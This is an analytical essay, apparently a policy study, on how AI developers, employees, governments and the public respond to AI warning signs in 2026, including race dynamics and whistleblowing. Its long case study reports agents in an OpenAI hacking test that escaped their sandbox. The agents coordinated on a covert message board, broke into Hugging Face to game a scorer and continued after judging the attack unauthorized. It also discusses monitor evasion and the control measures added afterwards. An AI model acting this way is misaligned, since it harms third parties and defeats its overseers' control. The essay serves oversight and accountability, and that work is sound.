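Moving the argument to before training makes sense, since a model can break out of a test long before any customer uses it. But there is no finished model to examine at that stage, so the argument has to rest partly on the training environment and partly on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. An engineer can check whether the environment's network is sealed and who can stop the run, but the forecast is much harder to check.

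A good safety case would state what training result would prove the forecast wrong and oblige the developer to stop. An independent reader should also look for missing evidence, because the kind of error Bowkis and colleagues worry about could make a bad case persuasive.

### Does having no answer lead to denial?

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from health psychology, predicts that people who feel threatened will deal with the danger if they think they can. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the danger. On this view, a politician who hears that AI may be catastrophic, and that nobody agrees what to do about it, has a motive to decide that the danger isn't real.

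The evidence from bystander research is mixed. The Chinese bullying survey and the study of climate helplessness both linked low confidence to a weaker sense of duty, but in the survey, low confidence was only weakly related to how serious pupils thought bullying was. Helplessness may therefore weaken people's sense of responsibility more than it distorts their view of the facts.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also acknowledged a serious danger while asking for tools that didn't yet exist. But they are specialists who chose to sign, so other people may react differently. A fair test would be to give two groups of legislators the same warning, include a workable plan for only one group, and ask both how serious they think the danger is.

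### Plans, drills and training

People can prepare to help without knowing how to make AGI safe. An engineer can find out today whom to call if an agent leaves its test environment, who is authorized to shut it down, and whom to try next if nobody answers. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write and practise such escalation rules, and that governments protect whistleblowers and create channels for employees to disclose problems.

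Legislators can decide who can declare an AI emergency, and give that body technical staff and a monitored phone line, so that a warning doesn't sit unread in an inbox as OpenAI's did in Australia. Citizens can't test or contain a model, but they can ask candidates who would be in charge if an AI agent escaped, which might prompt those who don't know to find out.

Written plans take little effort to prepare, and they spare people from inventing a response under pressure. But planners have to guess what will happen, and the RAND players couldn't choose a response until they knew who was attacking. Plans should therefore begin with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating affected systems and preserving evidence.

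Drills expose the faults in a plan. The RAND exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players, so a minister should be able to find time for it. An even simpler drill would be to send a false warning to the official address and time the reply, which might have revealed the problem with the Australian inbox. The US–China channel could be tested the same way once it exists. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking", and regular test messages would be an easy way to start one.

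Training can make people able to carry out instructions. Slaatten and colleagues included practice in their lessons on harassment, on the theory that people are more likely to act when they feel capable of it, but their published plan can't show whether the practice worked. An AI company could use the same method by having engineers rehearse stopping a run and explaining why to a manager who wants it to continue.

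A government drill should include the companies. Players in RAND's exercise noted that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue model work in the private sector, and that officials would depend on the owners of affected networks for information.

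## What stops those who know what to do from doing it?

Even an engineer who has learned from a drill how to stop a training run may hesitate, because stopping it could lead to losing their job or to the company falling behind a competitor that carries on. Risks like these are the main obstacle at the fifth step, and they differ a good deal between kinds of bystander.

### Why a developer won't slow down alone

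Imagine two AI developers, A and B, which can each slow down or keep racing. The invented scores below show how good each outcome would be for A, counting both its profits and its chance of avoiding a disaster. B faces the same choice.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 8 | 1 |
| **A races** | 6 | 3 |

A does best if both slow down, because the technology becomes safer and neither company loses ground. It does worst if it slows down alone, since it loses customers and B builds the dangerous system anyway. Let *p* be the chance, as A sees it, that B will slow down. Slowing down is better for A on average when

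8*p* + (1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above one half. A can therefore sincerely want both companies to slow down and still keep racing, because it expects B to race. More rivals make this harder if a single racer is enough to spoil the result, because A then needs better than even odds that all of them will slow down.

If racing while B slows down were worth 9 to A instead of 6, perhaps because A would capture most of the market, A would do better by racing no matter what B did. Assurances about B would then not change A's decision. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the version with a 6 an assurance game. It is hard to tell from outside which game a company is in, because in both it says that everyone should slow down and keeps racing. One way to find out is to offer it an agreement that outsiders can verify and that its rivals have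 accepted. A company that still refuses probably has more to gain from racing than it admits.

Besides profit, a company may keep going because it thinks things are more likely to go right if it builds advanced AI before others do. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the user RogerDearnaley imagined a company that sees an 80% chance of things going right if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But the argument assumes that the company would win the race by staying in. If its chance of winning is one half, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome only from 60% to 70%. If an extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers that chance by more than 10 points, the company would do more good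 by leaving.

Every developer can make this argument about itself. If five companies each think they are the most careful, all five will keep racing, even though at most one of them can be right.

### What Anthropic promised, and on what conditions

Anthropic has moved towards this reasoning. Its first safety framework, in September 2023, sorted models into numbered safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 safeguards, but without the detailed tests it had promised for signs of level 4. Anthropic replied that it had defined level 4's capability thresholds and that the 2023 policy was outdated.

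In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company is at least candid about the incentives, but this condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

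In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

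His plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised only one of them unconditionally.

| Step | Whose agreement it needs | What had followed by December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | The company's own | Anthropic committed itself, and OpenAI pledged to do the same |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace | Rivals', and the government's for some forms of coordination | The White House accord, which leaves each company to set its own pace |
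| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | Washington's and Beijing's, among others | A planned channel for reporting incidents |

Evaluators don't by themselves slow a company's training, so the unconditional promise was also the one least likely to make Anthropic lose its lead. Even so, it was hard to keep in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says they haven't given the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

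Rivals quickly agreed with Amodei but were slower to commit themselves. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators at OpenAI too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this commits him to no particular policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they had developed. Holding back a product protects its users, but a model that no customer can buy can still do harm, as the one behind the Hugging Face attack did.

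On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law binding all the leading developers and listed what Anthropic was already doing by itself. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

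The essay allows a rough comparison between the wait Anthropic will impose on itself and the one it would accept if every company had to wait. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic would therefore accept a wait at least four times as long if its competitors had to wait too, roughly as a company in an assurance game would.

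However, Amodei declines to do some things for reasons other than the sacrifice involved. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI promises great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with the campaigners about what would help, which is the fourth step, rather than failing to carry out a plan he believes in.

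### What speaking out costs staff

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a claim to nearly $2 million to criticise his former employer, OpenAI. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left, and by refusing he risked losing equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case. OpenAI had created this cost by contract and could remove it whenever it chose.

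Suppose an engineer has $2 million at stake and sees a one-in-five chance of losing it by speaking out. Speaking out then costs the engineer $400,000 on average, while almost all the benefit goes to other people.

Dismissal is a less certain consequence of speaking up, because outsiders can rarely tell why someone was fired. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believed he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

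OpenAI denied this. Its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, said that an investigation had found the three violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Either account could be true, but a colleague who can't tell which one is may decide it is safer not to talk to METR. Even a justified dismissal can therefore frighten other staff if the employer keeps its reasons private.

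Some people act despite what they could lose. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, who left a safety team to hold AI companies to account. Benton wrote that many safety researchers he knows want to do what is right for the world but feel trapped, because if their company stops, someone less conscientious takes its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm.

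Resignations like these attract attention, but they remove worried people from the places where they could see the next warning sign. They are also a poor measure of how many staff are afraid to speak, because the public hears mostly from people who were not afraid.

Dozier and Miceli argued in 1985 that whistleblowing is a form of helping, with both selfish and unselfish motives, and that the five steps can describe how an employee decides whether to report wrongdoing. *Empowering bystanders* makes a similar argument about universities. It cites workplace surveys that followed people over time and found that the most commonly reported barrier to intervening was fear of retaliation or harm to one's career. Witnesses who had seen earlier complaints fail also came to expect that another complaint would achieve nothing.

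The paper on universities recommends acting with allies, because coordinated support makes retaliation less likely. This advice seems to apply to AI employees too, although the paper doesn't test the model it proposes, and an experienced AI engineer can probably find another employer more easily than a doctoral student can find another supervisor. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acted together, but about a quarter of them still withheld their names.

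American law offers these people limited help. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, but many dangers from AI aren't illegal. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation, but Congress has passed no equivalent. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

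A law focused on reports to the government might not have helped Korbak, whose dispute with OpenAI was about what he had told a private organisation.

### What acting costs governments and voters

Governments face a version of the developers' payoff table. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Each government can point to the other as a reason not to slow down first.

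Slowing AI could also be expensive at home. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Scripps News reported that an AI sell-off had dragged down the main American share indexes. Voters with pensions might blame any president whose new rules came just before a fall in share prices.

Legislators face more personal risks. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, the same month Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill died, but its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat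 a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't end his career.

November's elections probably made it safer for politicians to support new rules. Democrats, who are promising to investigate AI companies, won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring mention that one incoming member, William Lawrence, had called for a pause in AI development, though he campaigned mainly against a local data center. But the president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, Democrats would need about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators.

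Members of the public risk much less by acting. Writing to a representative takes a few minutes, and switching chatbots doesn't put anyone's job at risk. Polls about AI mostly measure opinions and seldom actions, so it is hard to say how many worried people have acted. Signatures give a rough idea. Even if all of the roughly 50,000 people who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement had been American adults, they would have been only about one in 5,000 American adults. Yet most Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

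This gap can't show that the public fails at the fifth step, because most people had probably never heard of the statement, and some who had would have opposed a ban. Signing takes little effort, so people who knew of the statement and agreed with it but didn't sign were more likely deterred by doubt that their signature would make any difference than by the effort. Researchers could learn more by asking worried people whether they have contacted a politician, given money or joined a campaign in the past year, and asking those who haven't what stopped them.

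### Developers that did stop

At this step, developers sometimes act on their good intentions despite what they stand to lose. Several held back in 2026, in addition to OpenAI, which paused in August.

| What the developer did | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in the summer | Its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests | Several weeks |
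| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests | It cancelled the planned October release |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January |

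Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in a post on 31 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's September pause was shorter. The Press Trust of India dated the incident behind it to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and cut off internet access, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

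But OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

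Most of these decisions followed trouble with the developer's own models. They also required little sacrifice by the standards of the race, since OpenAI lost less than two weeks of training in September and already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it shelved the successor. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the shelving as a safety decision. It is perhaps the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a warning sign in the product's behavior.

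Anthropic's November delay fits the pattern less well. Amodei said that no incident prompted it. He also wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and if the gap is three months, a six-week delay is nearly half of it. RogerDearnaley noted that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. If so, Anthropic slowed down when its closest rival had already slowed, which is when a developer loses least by slowing, according to the payoff table.

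A delay can also change a company's plans less than it seems to. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that an employee would expose such a trick. But the employee would have to be willing to risk the consequences, so evaluators with access to records of the company's chip use would be a safer check.

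These cases are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up several weeks, and occasionally a product, for safety. Nobody has yet seen one give up a year while its rivals carried on. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of preparation.

### Lowering the cost of acting

Verified mutual commitments work best for a company that would slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In the first payoff table, A slows down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow down too. A statement on social media may not persuade A, but a report from an evaluator inside B might. Companies would also need legal permission to agree on a pace, and Amodei has asked for government help with this. None of this would change the decision of a company in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains from racing even when it is certain that everyone else will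 stop.

Such a company needs a penalty for racing. Take the version in which A gains 9 by racing alone, and suppose the law takes 3 points from any company that races. If B slows down, A now scores 6 for racing and 8 for slowing down. If B races, A scores 0 for racing and 1 for slowing down. A therefore does better by slowing down whatever B does. But the penalty has to be large enough. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of turnover may be too small for a company that expects to lead a trillion-dollar industry, and an order to withdraw a model may matter more.

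Liability penalizes a company only after something has gone wrong. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Amodei supports keeping ordinary liability, even for companies that obey safety laws, but doesn't think it is enough.

He is probably right, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the expected loss to a company worth $1.3 trillion is at most $13 billion, about an eighth of the harm. Liability therefore gives a developer good reason to prevent a break-in at a hospital but much too little to prevent a catastrophe.

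Congress could protect staff disclosures to approved evaluators as well as to officials. It could also require employers to give dismissed safety staff their reasons in writing. This would give a court something to examine and make clear to Korbak's former colleagues what they are allowed to do, but it wouldn't settle who was right about him.

Rules that bind every competitor would remove much of a company's fear of slowing down alone. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. Critics such as Representative Greg Casar think the proposal is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

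A federal law could also make things worse if it replaced stronger state laws. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements for audits and incident reports, although Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to.

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind. If a 60-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 60 days, and Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, a six-month lead would be gone after three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could do other research while they waited, and Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down too. Still, American negotiators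 would have limited time to get China to accept a similar rule.

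## How far did the response to the attack on Hugging Face get?

OpenAI and outside investigators have documented the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, more fully than most warning signs, so we can follow one conduct sign through all five steps. OpenAI acted within days of learning that its agents were responsible. But some of its staff had seen agents breaking the rules in late May, and the tests that led to the attack still went ahead.

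### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could hack. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They turned an internal software service into a message board, used flaws in the same service to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

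Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on the attack for METR and Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to fool it. The agents could already produce correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

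### What OpenAI saw before the attack

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service that held their message board | Security staff fixed the flaws they found and rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
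| 7–8 July | Built a new board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16–17 July | Kept attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, trace the attack to its agents on 20 July and disclose this the next day |

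OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. While investigating the alert, its staff found login details for Hugging Face accounts and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed signs and failed to act on them, two failures that happened at different points. On 27 June, the on-call staff noticed the activity and knew about the message board, but apparently took it for odd behaviour in a test. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the staff's advice. The company has since promised to settle who can stop a run, which suggests that responsibility was also unclear.

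By 5 July, the information had got lost between teams. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. They closed the routes they knew about, but the agents found new ones about a day after the tests resumed.

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It admitted a mistake only in the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote that they "should have".

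### A security lapse, a bad test or a loss of control?

OpenAI came to see the attack as more serious over five weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described "an unprecedented cyber incident" in which the models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test. By 26 August, it called the attack a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

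Early press coverage was milder. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Carreira may be right about the aim, but the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published in August, contradicts Fortune. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO".

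There is good evidence that the test was badly designed. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents would have had less reason to cheat if they could have got credit for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions its customers get. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less so about anyone who runs a similar model without those instructions.

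A security lapse explains how the agents got out, and impossible tasks help explain why they tried, but neither explains why so many continued after recognising that the attack was off limits. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI's review of earlier training showed that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This is good evidence of a problem with the models themselves, though the agents were still trying to pass a test.

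In the technical report, OpenAI also called the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. That is hard to reconcile with calling it a warning shot, which is useful only if something similar might happen again. The attack seems to have been unusually severe, but the behaviour itself was not unusual. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

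### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack.

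OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It is therefore impossible to tell how long it would have paused for the attack alone. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the company decided for itself that it was safe to restart.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost" in slowing down and adding safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is modest for a leading AI developer.

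The most useful new rule covers what staff do after an alert, since better detection might achieve little without such a rule. When the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

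OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't used them on these tests. It later replayed the July activity through its expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The replay favours the new system, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the attack in mind.

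A real incident on 20 September provides better evidence. When another model reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident led to a further pause. In July, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. The September figures are also OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the changes made a real difference.

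OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework under which it later classed Astra as Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the revision with both the attack and Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes stricter practices, including safety cases, a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and no live internet access in frontier training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

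It is less clear who at OpenAI is in charge of these rules. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In November, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models. METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced the company to act, and OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord. California had also sued the company before the announcement, so the attack was at most one of several causes.

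### Other developers

Other developers knew about the attack by 21 July at the latest, and ITPro says it set off a wave of admissions about similar incidents, including the Medicare breach. Several companies later took responsibility for their own models, but they disagreed about what was necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. These positions are compatible, since a company can suspend one kind of training without suspending a model, but they show that OpenAI's main rival didn't treat the attack as a reason for everyone to stop.

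METR wants companies across the industry to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues had much less freedom. Their scope excluded earlier events in training and OpenAI's handling of the attack, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

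A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If companies wouldn't grant it, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring it after severe incidents. This seems sensible, because the people who decided on 27 June not to stop the test worked for the company that set the investigators' terms.

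### Washington and the public

On 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman a six-page letter opening an inquiry. Hawley, a Republican, chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions, demanded answers and records by 1 October, and called the decision to continue testing "reckless".

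Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* objects that the independent investigators didn't determine when OpenAI found out. But OpenAI's own report largely supports Hawley. Some employees knew, and on 27 June they advised against stopping. An inquiry with access to the company's records could determine whether senior leaders knew too.

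Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models immediately. Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. OpenAI's spokesman answered the inquiries by calling the attack a warning and pointing to the company's report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. In 2024, according to the same article, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little about it.

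The rest of the government's response was mixed. The White House accord left each company responsible for its own safety, but the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI in October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the most serious view, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blaming a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety.

The public could read about the attack from July onward, but it is hard to know how many people did or what they thought of it. The AP-NORC poll covered AI in general, so it can't show at which of the five steps people stopped.

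| Actor | Notice | Interpret | Take responsibility | Know how to help | Act | Where the response stopped | Support for this reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before the attack | Some staff, from late May | A problem with a test or its security | Unclear who could stop the test | Yes, stop the test | Fixed flaws and restarted the test | Interpretation, perhaps also responsibility | Strong on events, weak on staff's reasons |
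| OpenAI from 20 July | Yes | A cyber incident, then a "warning shot" | Yes | Yes, for known faults | Paused, added safeguards, restarted | It passed all five steps, but must maintain the safeguards | Fairly strong, though mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Other developers | By 21 July | Serious, but not a reason for everyone to stop | For their own models | Partly | Disclosures and some pauses | No agreed response for the industry | Moderate for Anthropic, weak for others |
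| Congress | By early September at the latest | Some members saw a loss of control | Individual members | Members disagreed | Inquiries and bills, but no law | Knowing how to help, then acting | Moderate |
| Trump administration | Probably in July | Unclear | Left mostly to companies | It chose self-policing | A voluntary accord and subpoenas | Responsibility, through refusal | Weak, since the accord had other causes |
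| The public | Unknown share | Unknown | Many expect the government to act | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody can tell yet | Very weak |

### A warning shot or another Sputnik?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expected little from an event like this. They argued that warnings would be ambiguous, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They thought a clear disaster would probably come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so companies could say the lesson was to build better AI for defence. By the time AI systems escaped competently enough to convince everyone, they argued, it would be too late. They also noted that governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID, even though some experts thought the pandemic might have begun in a laboratory.

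Yudkowsky and Soares were right that people would draw conflicting lessons. In its first statement, OpenAI said defenders needed powerful AI to find weaknesses before attackers did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Anthropic thought its safeguards could make a pause unnecessary, while Sanders wanted to halt advanced development. Giving defenders better tools is a reasonable response to hacking, but it does little about agents that knowingly exceed their instructions. It is also the kind of response Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

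They were too pessimistic about whether anyone would react. They had written that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The attack was news for months, and OpenAI paused valuable training partly because of it. They also complained that companies just retrain a misbehaving model without working out what went wrong, but OpenAI traced the agents' cheating to behaviour that earlier training had rewarded. NASA still learned far more about the fatal Apollo 1 fire, their example of a proper investigation. Engineers traced that fire to a probable fault in particular wiring.

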